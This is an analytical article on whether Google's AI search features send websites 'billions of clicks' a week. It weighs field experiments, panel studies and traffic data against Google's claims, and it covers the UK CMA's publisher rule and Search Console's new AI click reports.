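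Alphabet attributes its revenue growth to more searches, higher spending by advertisers and better ad formats. All of these are possible whether unpaid clicks rise or fall, so the growth does not show that websites were getting fewer visits. Southern also warned that the results did not settle the argument about clicks.

### Claims about usage, volume and quality

Southern sorted Google's public statements into three classes, according to the data that we would need to test them.

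Pichai said in April that queries were at an all-time high, and Fox said in July that Search had reached its highest usage ever during a World Cup match. Both claims are about how much people search. Google could support them by publishing query counts, but more queries do not necessarily mean more clicks. Usage during a football match is a particularly poor guide to clicks, since many people only want the score, as Google pointed out in 2021.

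On the July earnings call, Pichai made a stronger claim about usage, saying that AI Mode and AI Overviews were increasing the number of searches. To test this, Google would have to compare people who have the AI features with similar people who don't, because the total number of searches might have grown anyway.

To test the daily and weekly volume claims, we would need actual counts and a definition of a click "through" an AI feature.

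Quality claims are about whether the remaining clicks are worth more to websites. They include Reid's statements that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" and that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks". For anyone to check these claims, Google would have to publish how quickly a visitor must return to search for the visit to count as a bounce, and what share of visits were bounces before and after the change.

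Southern also classed Reid's statement that total clicks were "relatively stable" as a claim about quality, although it is about volume. This statement comes closest to answering site owners, who wanted to know whether Google was sending fewer visits than before. Google could make it much more informative by giving the percentage change in total clicks.

### How fair the comparison with revenue is

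The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires Alphabet, as a company with publicly traded shares, to report its revenue regularly, but not to report visits to other companies' websites. Most companies would publish the revenue and keep the visit counts private, so Google's silence is weak evidence that the click numbers are bad.

Southern also overstated how easily outsiders can check the revenue, calling it the only set of numbers "that everyone can verify". Nobody outside Alphabet can add up its sales, and the quarterly figures are unaudited. People rely on them because Alphabet has to follow published accounting rules, can face penalties for false statements and has its annual accounts audited. Google could similarly make its click figure more trustworthy by publishing its counting rules and letting an independent auditor check the total, without releasing the underlying data.

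Southern also overstated the contrast. According to the follow-up article, Google made its claims about traffic in blog posts, interviews and social media, but Pichai had repeated the weekly figure to investors on the earnings call. The written earnings release does not include the figure, though it names LinkedIn and X as places where executives may post information that matters to investors. US law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts, on earnings calls as well as in filings. I think this makes it unlikely that Google invented the number, but it could have used a generous definition of a click.

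"You can't audit this aggregate with the data you have," Southern told site owners in the first article. Better data would not have let any site audit it either, because a bakery that knows it received 20 AI clicks last week still knows almost nothing about a worldwide total in the billions. Southern partly acknowledged this, writing that the figure was too broad for any individual site to recognise itself in it.

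Thousands of sites could learn more by pooling their data. If they received 100 million clicks from Search in a week and 8 million came through AI features, their AI share would be 8%. Estimating a worldwide total from that share would also require knowing how many clicks Search sends overall, and Google says only "billions". The group would also have to resemble the rest of the web, but sites that join such a project probably pay more attention to search traffic than most.

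Southern never said the weekly figure was false, and a figure that nobody outside Google can check may still be correct.

### The three disclosures

At the end of the follow-up, Search Engine Journal listed what Google would have to publish to close the gap:

1. Clicks and click-through rates in Search Console's AI reports.
2. The method behind its worldwide claims.
3. A breakdown of clicks by feature.

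Google had published none of these when the article came out. It began to provide the clicks and click-through rates on 1 December 2026.

The method would probably be the easiest for Google to publish, since it would take only a paragraph and need no numbers. It would also show whether the weekly figure includes clicks on the organic results below an AI Overview. Including those clicks could explain most of the difference from Pew's result.

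A breakdown by feature would also allow a comparison with Pew's study, which covered AI summaries on the results page but not AI Mode. Suppose Google sends 2 billion AI clicks a week. If 0.4 billion come from AI Overviews and 1.6 billion from AI Mode, the AI Overviews figure is within the range that Pew's 1% click rate would produce. If 1.6 billion come from AI Overviews instead, people must be clicking links in them at least three times as often as Pew's panel did, even if half of all searches show an AI Overview.

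### Other reactions in July

Writing at Search Engine Roundtable on 20 July, Schwartz responded to Fox by telling readers that "you and I see less traffic" from Google than before the AI features. That may well be true of Schwartz's readers, many of whom work on websites' search traffic, but they are not representative of the web.

Pixel Envy called the "billions of clicks" claim another way of saying that Google still has a monopoly on web search. The criticism has some merit, because Google handles about 96 billion searches a week and needs only two AI clicks per 100 searches to reach about 2 billion a week. A much smaller search engine could send people to websites from a far larger share of its searches and still not reach billions of clicks.

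Several people who replied to Fox's post on X complained that the click figure had no denominator, according to PPC Land. One person asked about Google's plan for sharing revenue with the sites whose information it uses in AI answers, and another warned that a number of websites would gradually disappear. Adding a denominator would not fully address these two concerns, because a site can receive some clicks and still earn too little to pay for its articles.

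Pixel Envy and Schwartz linked Google's use of the figure to a New York Times article on AI search and the open web. Pixel Envy wrote that Google was repeating its claim only because the newspaper had asked for comment. The San Juan Daily Star reprinted Conger's article on 27 July as *Google is building an AI fence around the internet it once championed*. If Google did release the figure in response to a reporter, that would explain the timing but would not make the figure less accurate.

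According to UCLA Anderson Review, Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, told the New York Times that for publishers "Google Zero is already here". Google Zero is a future in which the search engine sends websites no traffic. Google still sends billions of clicks, so Patel was presumably describing losses large enough to threaten a business. UCLA Anderson Review also notes that Business Insider's organic search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. About two of those three years came before AI Overviews launched, so this is the kind of example Fox had objected to.

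PPC Land (2026) made a comparison similar to Southern's, using a single publisher. On 22 July, the day of Alphabet's results, the British newspaper company Reach reported that referrals from Google had fallen 55% in a year. It halved its interim dividend and told investors it was no longer modelling a recovery. This is strong evidence that Reach lost a large share of its Google referrals, but it does not conflict with Fox's worldwide figure. Referrals from Google can also include visits from products other than Search.

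Some publishers were considering leaving Google altogether. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) collected quotations from a Wall Street Journal report. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, said that blocking Google was "100% on the table". Others were more cautious than the headline suggests. Politico employees had talked about limiting bots' access to free articles. An Economist executive said that leaving Google entirely was not part of the current discussion and that "traffic can be choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic".

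Publishers who want Google to pay them have a reason to threaten publicly to block it. But a publisher that blocked Google would lose both its ordinary search clicks and its AI clicks, so the threat is believable only if those clicks have become much less valuable to the publisher.

Neither of Southern's articles includes a response from Google, and PPC Land found no Google reply among the answers to Fox on X. Google had said, in a statement Schwartz quoted, that it left clicks out of the AI reports because it was "continuing to work with website owners" to learn which information would help them most. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Google already showed clicks and click-through rates in its ordinary Search Console reports and knew that owners used them.

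Schwartz thought the real reason for the omission was that Google did not want people to compare click-through rates in AI features with those in traditional search. A delay in deciding how to count clicks inside a conversation could also explain it, and Schwartz offered no direct evidence of the motive.

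## What outside studies measure and what they cannot test

The weekly figure is a gross number. It counts the clicks that AI features send to websites and leaves out any clicks that those features prevent. Publishers care about the net effect, which compares the clicks they get from searches with AI features to the clicks the same searches would have brought without them. For AI Overviews:

net effect = clicks on AI links + clicks on ordinary results − clicks the same searches would have brought without the AI Overview

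Suppose 40 billion searches a week show an AI Overview, and without it those searches would bring websites 20 billion clicks. With it, people click ordinary results 13 billion times and links in the AI Overview 2 billion times. Google could truthfully report 2 billion clicks from AI Overviews, although websites get 15 billion clicks in total instead of 20 billion.

AI features may also lead people to search more, as Google says they do. In this example, extra searches that brought another 5 billion clicks would cancel the loss. Fully measuring the net effect therefore requires counting searches as well as clicks per search. The site that opted out of AI features to estimate its AI clicks could not measure the net effect, because AI answers still appeared on the results page, only without its links.

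### The field experiment

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured the net effect by hiding AI Overviews from some people and not others. The researchers, from the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

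The extension randomly assigned the 1,065 participants to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second, of 374, the extension removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search. The table compares the first two groups.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
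|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per 100 searches that triggered an AI Overview | 38 | 61 |
| Share of those searches with no click to a website | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to websites per 100 other searches | 63 | 66 |
| Share of other searches with no click to a website | 50% | 47% |

On searches that triggered them, AI Overviews cut unpaid clicks to outside websites by 38%. This is a net loss, because it counts clicks from anywhere on the results page, including those on links inside the AI Overview.

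A June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) raised the estimate slightly, to a 39.8% reduction in clicks and a 34.5% increase in zero-click searches. PPC Land gives the revised rates as 37 clicks per 100 searches with AI Overviews and 62 without.

Random assignment allows a causal claim. The two groups were alike in age, past browsing and attitudes to AI, and they searched during the same weeks, so a news event or a change to Google's rankings would have affected both. Google would have shown an AI Overview on 43% of searches in one group and 41% in the other, which suggests that both were looking for similar things. As a further check, the bottom half of the table covers pages that the extension did not change, and the differences there are small enough to be due to chance.

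Over 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to Google or were unsure, so few could have clicked more because they knew what the researchers were testing. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the groups after the two weeks and got consistent results.

The reduction of nearly 40% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which made up about 42% of the total. Across all searches, people who saw AI Overviews made 52 clicks per 100 searches, 19% fewer than the 64 made by people who did not see them. The 19% figure is the better one for a site whose visitors arrive from many kinds of search.

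The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where hiding them raised clicks from 32 to 60 per 100 searches. Hiding AI Overviews further down made no difference. However, Google chose where to put each overview, and it may place them lower on searches where people would click anyway. The revised paper found a clear effect on searches for information. It found no detectable effect on searches for a particular website or a purchase, but it included far fewer of those searches.

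### Limits of the experiment

All participants were US desktop users who searched with Google, used only Chrome and had agreed to let researchers watch them browse. The screening also removed people who rarely used Google. Most searches happen on phones, and a phone user in India may behave differently.

The experiment's evidence on the number of searches is also weaker than its summary suggests. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups. People with AI Overviews made 98 searches each in the two weeks, about five more than people without them, but by the usual 95% standard, the data are compatible with anything from an 11% reduction to a 29% increase. Google's claim that AI features make people search more could therefore be true.

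Extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those with AI Overviews made about 16 clicks each on the affected searches, compared with between 23 and 24 for those without. These are totals per person, so they include clicks from any extra searches.

The two-week experiment was too short to show whether AI Overviews keep people using Google. Seufert said on the podcast that people at Google had asked what else the company could have done when ChatGPT threatened its business. If Google had left AI out of Search and its users had moved to chatbots, websites might have lost those clicks anyway. The experiment compares today's Google with and without AI Overviews, so it cannot show what would have happened if Google had never built them.

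The comparison page is also slightly artificial. Google has long shown other instant answers, such as featured snippets, which quote a passage from one website at the top of the results. It might have shown more of these without AI Overviews, and they take clicks from websites too. The extension only hid the AI Overview and closed the space it left, so the comparison may overstate how many clicks websites would regain if Google dropped the feature.

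### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google's main defence against findings like these is that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks". The experiment offers a good test of this. People made 62 clicks per 100 affected searches with AI Overviews hidden, compared with 37 with them shown. If a fifth of the 37 clicks were bounces and all 25 extra clicks were too, the share of bounces would rise from a fifth to more than half when AI Overviews were hidden, which should be easy to see.

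According to PPC Land, the revised paper found no meaningful difference between the groups in bounce rate, how often people pressed the back button to return to the results, or how long they stayed on the page. The paper counted a visit as a bounce if it lasted under ten seconds with no further activity.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the lost clicks were mostly worthless, at least for desktop users. It does not show whether clicks on the AI links are unusually valuable, because the participants made too few of them. Sen also accepted on the podcast that Google might be measuring later outcomes, such as purchases, which the extension could not record.

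At the end of the study, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5. If AI Overviews had spared people a lot of pointless visits, we might expect the group that had them to be more satisfied. But Agarwal pointed out that people might not remember small conveniences two weeks later.

### Visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the net effect of AI Overviews on one very large website, Wikipedia. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, from December 2023 to December 2024. They did the same for French.

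Search visits to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia is one of the sites AI Overviews link to most. The data include visits through those links, so the links did not make up for the clicks Wikipedia lost.

The study's effect is much smaller than the experiment's, partly because its average includes many people who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%. Google also showed AI Overviews on only some searches, and the data include visits from other search engines.

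The method assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. The two moved together fairly closely in the five months before the launch, but something else could have affected English readers more, such as faster adoption of chatbots. The researchers calculated that the decline in the German comparison stays statistically clear as long as such a disturbance is no more than 40% of the largest change seen before the launch. That margin is modest, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

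AI Overviews may help some sites and hurt others by changing where readers go. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research that found more comments on Reddit after AI Overviews began to show its discussions, though more comments do not necessarily mean more clicks from Google.

### Fewer clicks per search

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) reports that 68% of US searches end without a click, the most widely quoted number in the debate. The figure is based on Similarweb's panel of desktop and mobile users from January to April 2026. It counts all searches, with or without AI, so it does not directly measure the effect of AI Overviews.

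Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* splits the 68% into 39% of searches that ended with no further action and 29% that led to another Google search. For every 1,000 searches, 232 clicks, excluding those on advertisements, went to the open web, meaning websites outside Google and its sister companies. SparkToro's 2024 study found 360.

If both numbers are right, Americans would have had to make 55% more searches in 2026 than in 2024 for the open web to get as many clicks as before:

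360 ÷ 232 ≈ 1.55

Growth that fast seems unlikely, since Google reported about 5 trillion searches a year worldwide in both early 2025 and March 2026. This makes it harder to believe that total clicks in the United States held steady over those two years, although Reid was referring to worldwide clicks over a single year when she called them "relatively stable".

The comparison between years is weak, however. The 2024 data came from a different company, Datos, whose panel had different people and devices. Some of the drop from 360 to 232 may come from that change. The 2026 study also assumes that two thirds of searches happen on phones, and treats ten seconds without activity on a phone as the end of a search. Fishkin has a forthcoming book about zero-click marketing, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

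The 2026 data also give some support to Google's old objection that people often reword their searches. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* reports that between the two studies, the share of searches leading to another search rose by 7.2 percentage points, while the zero-click share rose by 7.56 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from people searching again rather than stopping after the first results page. Some of them may have clicked a website after a later search.

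Fishkin blames AI Overviews for most of the increase, saying they appear on over 20% of searches and reduce click-through rates by nearly 60%. Search Engine Journal traced both numbers to Ahrefs, so the SparkToro study does not independently confirm the Ahrefs result, though people often cite the two together.

### Comparing different searches

Ahrefs, Seer Interactive and the Pew Research Center all compared searches that show an AI Overview with searches that don't. But Google decides which searches get one, and it tends to choose those that a short text can answer. In Pew's data, AI Overviews appeared on 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of searches with ten or more, PPC Land reported. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have clicked much, while someone who types the name of their bank nearly always will. The two groups of searches would therefore have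 different click rates even if AI Overviews had no effect.

Ahrefs dealt with part of this problem by also looking at the same searches before AI Overviews existed. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, used Search Console data for 300,000 search phrases, half of which triggered an AI Overview in December 2025. The other half were searches for information that did not. Law compared the desktop click-through rate of the top-ranking page in December 2023 and December 2025:

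- With an AI Overview in 2025, it fell from 7.3% to 1.6%.
- Without one, it fell from 7.6% to 3.9%.

Law assumed that, without AI Overviews, the first group's rate would have fallen in the same proportion as the second's, to 3.7%. The actual rate of 1.6% is 58% lower than that.

The design is reasonable, but the result depends on the assumption. The searches that Google answers with an AI Overview are probably also the easiest to take to ChatGPT, so they might have lost more clicks than the others anyway. The click-through rate also halved on searches without an AI Overview. Of the 5.7 points lost on searches with one, Law would have expected a decline of about 3.5 anyway, which leaves about 2.2 attributed to AI Overviews.

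Law's article calls the result a correlation in one place and a reduction caused by AI Overviews in others. Ahrefs' press release, *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026), presents it only as causal. Its title is wrong even if AI Overviews caused the reduction, because the 58% applies only to the top-ranking page, on desktop, for searches with an AI Overview. In the same data, the tenth-ranked page's click-through rate was only 19% lower than expected.

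Fox complains that some studies blame AI for losses that came before AI Overviews. That complaint partly applies to Law's comparison, which starts five months before the launch, although its second group of searches is meant to remove such earlier losses. The complaint does not apply to the field experiment, because both groups searched in early 2026.

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) followed 53 brands and 5.47 million search queries from January 2025 to February 2026. The organic click-through rate on searches with AI Overviews fell from 3.2% to 1.3% over 2025, then rose to 2.4% by February 2026. On searches without them, the rate rose from 2.8% to 3.8% over the whole period.

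The agency had predicted a continued decline and, to its credit, published the result that contradicted its forecast. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend. The forecast also did not adjust for the time of year, and December may be a poor month for clicks. Even after the recovery, the click rate was still well below the rate for searches without an AI Overview.

Seer labelled each query by whether it showed an AI Overview in the latest check, then applied that label to every earlier month. Some queries in the AI Overview group may therefore not have shown one in January 2025, which could explain why that group began the year with the higher click-through rate. Seer also suspects that the other group's rate improved because Google was adding AI Overviews to the searches least likely to bring clicks, leaving that group with searches that were more likely to bring them.

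Another of Seer's findings shows how a falling click-through rate can be misleading. In October 2025, the rate for brands with a link in the AI Overview dropped by half, from 2.52% to 1.21%, because their impressions doubled, from 15.8 million to 33.1 million. Their clicks barely changed, going from about 399,000 to 400,000.

### Pew's panel and Google's objection

Pew's data are older, from March 2025, but they cover everything a panel of ordinary people searched for. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, July 2026) gives a fuller account of the study. The panel made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of them produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on pages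 with an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

The researchers then adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for differences in how often people click, and the gap remained. For searches that were not questions and did not contain both a noun and a verb, their published coefficients imply that an AI Overview lowered the odds of a click by about 47% for a two-word search and about 39% for a ten-word one. These factors therefore don't fully explain the gap, but searches of the same length and form can still differ in how much reading they call for. Chapekis and colleagues state that their data do not support causal claims. Press coverage was less careful, with Fortune (2025) writing that AI Overviews "are eating search".

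When Pew published its results in July 2025, Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". It told MediaPost that AI features let people ask more questions, which creates new opportunities for websites. Google did not explain what was skewed. Pew's panel was small and entirely American, but it came from a sample of home addresses designed to represent US adults, and the researchers did not pick the searches. Google would have had a better case if it had objected that the study compared different kinds of search.

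Google's statement that it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic could be true even if AI Overviews caused the whole of Pew's gap. With AI Overviews on 18% of searches, and counting the 1% of visits that led to a link in the summary, the average would fall from 15 clicks per 100 visits to about 14:

0.82 × 15 + 0.18 × (8 + 1) ≈ 13.9

That is a reduction of about 7%, which an 8% rise in searches would offset. Pew's result and Google's reply can therefore both be true, although a publisher that specialises in the affected searches could still lose much of its traffic.

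### What the studies suggest about the weekly figure

None of these studies counts AI clicks worldwide, so none can confirm or refute the weekly figure. SparkToro does not separate AI links from other links, and Ahrefs and Seer measured click-through rates for ordinary rankings or for particular brands. Only Pew and the field experiment give a number for clicks on links inside AI Overviews.

Pew's 1% could be too low or too high. The researchers matched the panel's visits in March to links that they collected on 10 and 11 April, without seeing the pages that the panel saw. Google's AI may have cited different pages by then, so Pew may have missed some clicks. But if a page appeared in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the AI Overview.

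The experiment gives a higher rate. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that links in AI Overviews produced "about 8% of all clicks". They did not say which clicks they meant. If they meant clicks on searches with an AI Overview, the rate is about 3 per 100 such searches (8% of 37 clicks). If they meant all the clicks participants made from Google, it is about 10 per 100. Sen said the share was higher than Pew's, but Pew's 1% is a share of visits. As a share of clicks on pages with an AI Overview, it would be about 11%.

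Google handles about 96 billion searches a week. If 41% of them showed an AI Overview, as in the revised experiment, those 39 billion searches would produce between 1.2 billion and 3.9 billion clicks on AI links. If only 20% did, the range would be 0.6 billion to 1.9 billion. Fox's minimum of 2 billion is plausible because it falls within the first range, though it is slightly above the second.

The share of searches with an AI Overview may have been higher by autumn. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026) reports that Ahrefs found them on 78.3% of the US desktop results pages it collected in September for searches without a brand name. But Ahrefs chose those searches itself, and they may not match what people type.

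These estimates are probably too high for the average user. Participants in the experiment made 52 clicks to websites per 100 searches even with AI Overviews, more than twice the rate that SparkToro found for the open web. They also used desktop computers, where AI Overviews showed up to three links at once. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, the links may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more".

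AI Mode would add to the total. Participants whom the extension sent there clicked through to websites 36 times per 100 conversations. If AI Mode's billion monthly users started an average of two conversations a week, that would be 720 million clicks a week. But many participants in this group dropped out or found ways around the extension, and people who choose AI Mode may use it differently from people who have no choice.

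The experiment also makes it possible to compare gross and net clicks without estimating Google's worldwide traffic. For every 100 searches with an AI Overview, participants clicked its links 3 to 10 times, but websites got 25 fewer clicks overall. That is a net loss of 2.5 to 8 clicks for each click on an AI Overview link. If people elsewhere behave at all similarly, the AI Overview clicks in Google's weekly figure come with a net loss several times their number.

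## How Google came to report AI clicks to site owners

Outside researchers had to estimate clicks from AI features because Google did not report them separately. A site's ordinary Search Console report already included impressions and clicks from links in AI Overviews, but until June 2026 owners could not tell which of those came from AI. Google separated out the impressions first and the clicks six months later.

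| From | Separate AI data in Search Console | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | Impressions, by page, country, device and date | Some sites, starting in the UK |
| 31 August 2026 | The same | All sites with enough data |
| 1 December 2026 | Clicks and click-through rates as well | Sites worldwide, as the release reached them |

### The June reports

On 3 June, Google launched one report for AI features in Search and another for Discover, its feed of articles suggested without a search. Both gave figures down to the hour, but only the Search report separated phones, tablets and desktop computers.

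According to Google's help page, the Search report covers only unpaid links. Its tables show at most 1,000 rows, so they could not list every page of a newspaper with 50,000 pages.

Impressions gave site owners little idea of how many readers they were getting. According to Satish M (2026) in *Search Console AI Report*, the reports show whether a site was seen but not whether users chose it.

Google released the report to all websites on 31 August, according to Satish M. Some small sites may still not have seen it. During the expansion, Google's John Mueller said the report appears only if there is enough data to display, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

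### The control for leaving AI features

On the day it launched the reports, Google also began testing its switch for opting out of AI features. When a site opts out, Google stops using its pages to write AI answers and stops linking to them in AI features. Google said that opting out would not affect a site's ranking in the rest of Search.

*Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the control became available worldwide on 31 August. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, complained that publishers must opt out of all of them or none.

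Few publishers seemed willing to try it without click data. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews.

Dicker expected the data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when publishers that earn money from shopping articles would be reluctant to experiment. It came four days after Black Friday, during the Christmas shopping season.

### What the UK rule requires

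In October 2025 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, a legal designation that lets the CMA set rules for how a powerful company behaves in a particular market. On 3 June 2026, the day Google launched its AI reports, the CMA imposed the first of these rules, the Publisher Conduct Requirement.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content in AI search features. A publisher here is anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule covers a bakery's website as well as a newspaper's.

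The notice does not define "metrics". The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list what it expects Google to provide:

- Impressions, including data on where Google credits the publisher in an AI answer.
- Clicks from AI features to the publisher's site, with an easy way for the publisher to identify those visits.
- The click-through rate.

Each publisher should get its own figures, separate from those for ordinary search results, through a widely accessible service such as Search Console. The data should help publishers decide whether to use the opt-out control. Google may take a different approach if it can show the CMA that it still complies.

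The rule applies to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Abu-Fadel described the obligation as one towards "U.K. publishers", but it also entitles foreign publishers, such as American newspapers, to data about their UK readers, and it does not entitle UK publishers to data about their readers abroad.

Most of the rule came into force after six months, on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. It had argued that this would require constantly re-crawling websites and make Search less consistent for users, but later accepted that it could do this within nine months. The CMA said in its decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), that it had seen no evidence that page-level controls would require more crawling.

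### Google's objections to more detailed data

Publishers most often asked the CMA for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted impressions and click-through rates for each. It also asked for data on "zero-impression grounding". The term presumably means cases where Google uses a page to write an answer without showing a link to it, which an impression count doesn't include.

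Google replied that the two features increasingly work as one. Someone can read an AI Overview, ask a follow-up question in AI Mode and click a link there. If Google credited the click only to AI Mode, the data would not show the AI Overview's part in the visit. Google also said that separate figures would fluctuate too much to compare over time, and that a combined figure would be more stable and useful.

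The first argument has some merit, but a separate count would still correctly show where people clicked, and Google could publish the combined figure next to it. The second is hard to judge because the CMA removed Google's explanation of the fluctuations from the published decision.

The CMA did not require separate figures, saying it had not seen a convincing case that the rule needed more detailed data to work. Its later summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), describes the metrics as "aggregated across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode".

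The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group asked for data on how AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search. Those data would have come closest to the net effect that the field experiment measured, but the CMA left them out too.

Google also opposed new measures of click quality. It said most publishers could already judge their visitors using Search Console and their own website statistics, and that a new requirement would force it to reveal its methods while competitors kept theirs private.

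The CMA disagreed that publishers already had enough information. It required Google to indicate whether a visit came from an AI feature or another part of Search, but not to rate the clicks. A bakery, for example, could then check whether visitors from AI answers order more cakes than other visitors. The CMA thought publishers would trust their own assessments more than Google's.

This part of the rule could help test Google's claim about "quality clicks", but a publisher could assess only the clicks it received, not whether those it lost were mostly "bounce clicks".

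### From November to the December release

On 2 November, a month before the deadline, Google would not say whether click data was coming. It said it had nothing to announce about adding more AI data to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). Eight days later, Abu-Fadel wrote that Google had not confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would get the data.

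On 29 November, an anonymous source said that Google would add click data in the coming weeks, according to *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report* (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz guessed that Google would start with a few users bound by confidentiality agreements. Instead, Google began releasing the data to sites worldwide on 1 December, as it announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026).

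The release came two days before the UK deadline, and the new figures match two items on the CMA's list. The day before the release, the French search-marketing site Position Zéro mentioned the expected click data and the deadline together in *Search Console pourrait bientôt afficher les clics des IA* (2026), but the article does not establish why Google acted.

Google gave a different reason, saying the new data would "help websites optimize for all the ways people are searching" (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). It had also said in June that it would add more metrics over time.

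The evidence that the rule influenced the earlier changes is stronger. In March, while the CMA was consulting on its proposal, Google announced that it was developing a way to opt out of AI features. In its June announcement, Google named the CMA as a regulator it was working with. The CMA later wrote that Google was "already rolling out parts of the control and elements of enhanced transparency".

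The connection between the click data and the UK rule is an inference from the timing and content, but a reasonable one, because Google had to provide click data for UK searches by 3 December whatever else it planned. The rule does not explain why Google released the data worldwide. Google may have found one report for everyone simpler to run, or it may have wanted to answer criticism of its weekly figure.

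### What counts as a click

In the December report, a click means that a user "clicked to your site from a generative AI feature in Google Search", according to the updated help page quoted by Schwartz. Google defines impressions and click-through rate in the usual way, but counts only links in these features.

This definition excludes clicks on the organic results below an AI Overview, even if the reader looked further because of the Overview. It also excludes clicks on links in an AI answer that open another Google page, such as a map listing, because the reader has not reached the owner's site.

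It is less clear whether clicks on news links count. Abu-Fadel reported that Google has added rows of recent articles to its AI answers. A Top Stories link inside an AI Overview appears to be part of the AI feature, so a click on it should count. But Google might treat the row of stories as a separate element, and the definition alone does not settle this.

The click-through rate also depends on whether the owner looks at the whole site or at individual pages. Suppose an AI answer links to a bakery's bread page and its cake page, and the reader opens the bread page. Under the counting rules that Google published for the June report, the site as a whole has one impression, so one click gives it a click-through rate of 100%. In the table of pages, each page has its own impression, so adding up the pages gives one click from two impressions, a rate of 50%.

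One report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and another covers the AI features in Discover, according to Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. The combined Search figure can hide large differences. If a site gets 100 clicks from 5,000 AI impressions, its click-through rate is 2%. The clicks could have come from the two features in these proportions:

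- AI Mode: 90 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 9%.
- AI Overviews: 10 clicks from 4,000 impressions, or 0.25%.

Both features could also have a rate of 2%. The owner would see the same total either way and could not tell which feature was bringing readers. For the same reason, these figures cannot be compared directly with Pew's 1% for AI Overviews.

### Query groups and impression share

Google also announced query groups, which sort the searches where a site appeared in AI features into broad topics. A bakery owner might see that people found the bakery through questions about birthday cakes, but not what anyone typed.

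Schwartz reported that Google said it could not show individual searches because so many are "one-of-a-kind" and showing them would conflict with its privacy standards. This is plausible for long questions, because someone looking for a nut-free cake for a child's party in a small village might mention enough details for the baker to recognise them. The explanation is less convincing for short searches that thousands of people make, and Google already shows owners individual searches in its ordinary reports.

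Search Console had already used query groups in a summary of ordinary search performance. Google's *Insights report*, a help page, explains that each group is named after its best-performing search and that owners can open the full list of searches in it. If Google hides individual searches in the AI version, owners cannot see that list or compare their click-through rate for the same search with and without an AI Overview, as several of the outside studies tried to do.

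The third addition is an AI impression share. On 1 December, when owners were already starting to see clicks, Southern described the query groups and the impression share as still to come. "Impression share" could mean the share of a site's own impressions that come from AI features, such as 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%. It could also mean the site's share of all AI impressions on a topic, which would show how it compares with its competitors.

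### The weekly figure in December

Google repeated the weekly figure in its December announcement, writing that "these features are sending billions of clicks to the web every week". In that sentence, Google noted that people increasingly use the AI features, but it did not give a more exact total, explain its method, or say whether the number had grown since July. It then said that half of the sites with daily AI impressions had a higher click-through rate in the AI features than in Search overall.

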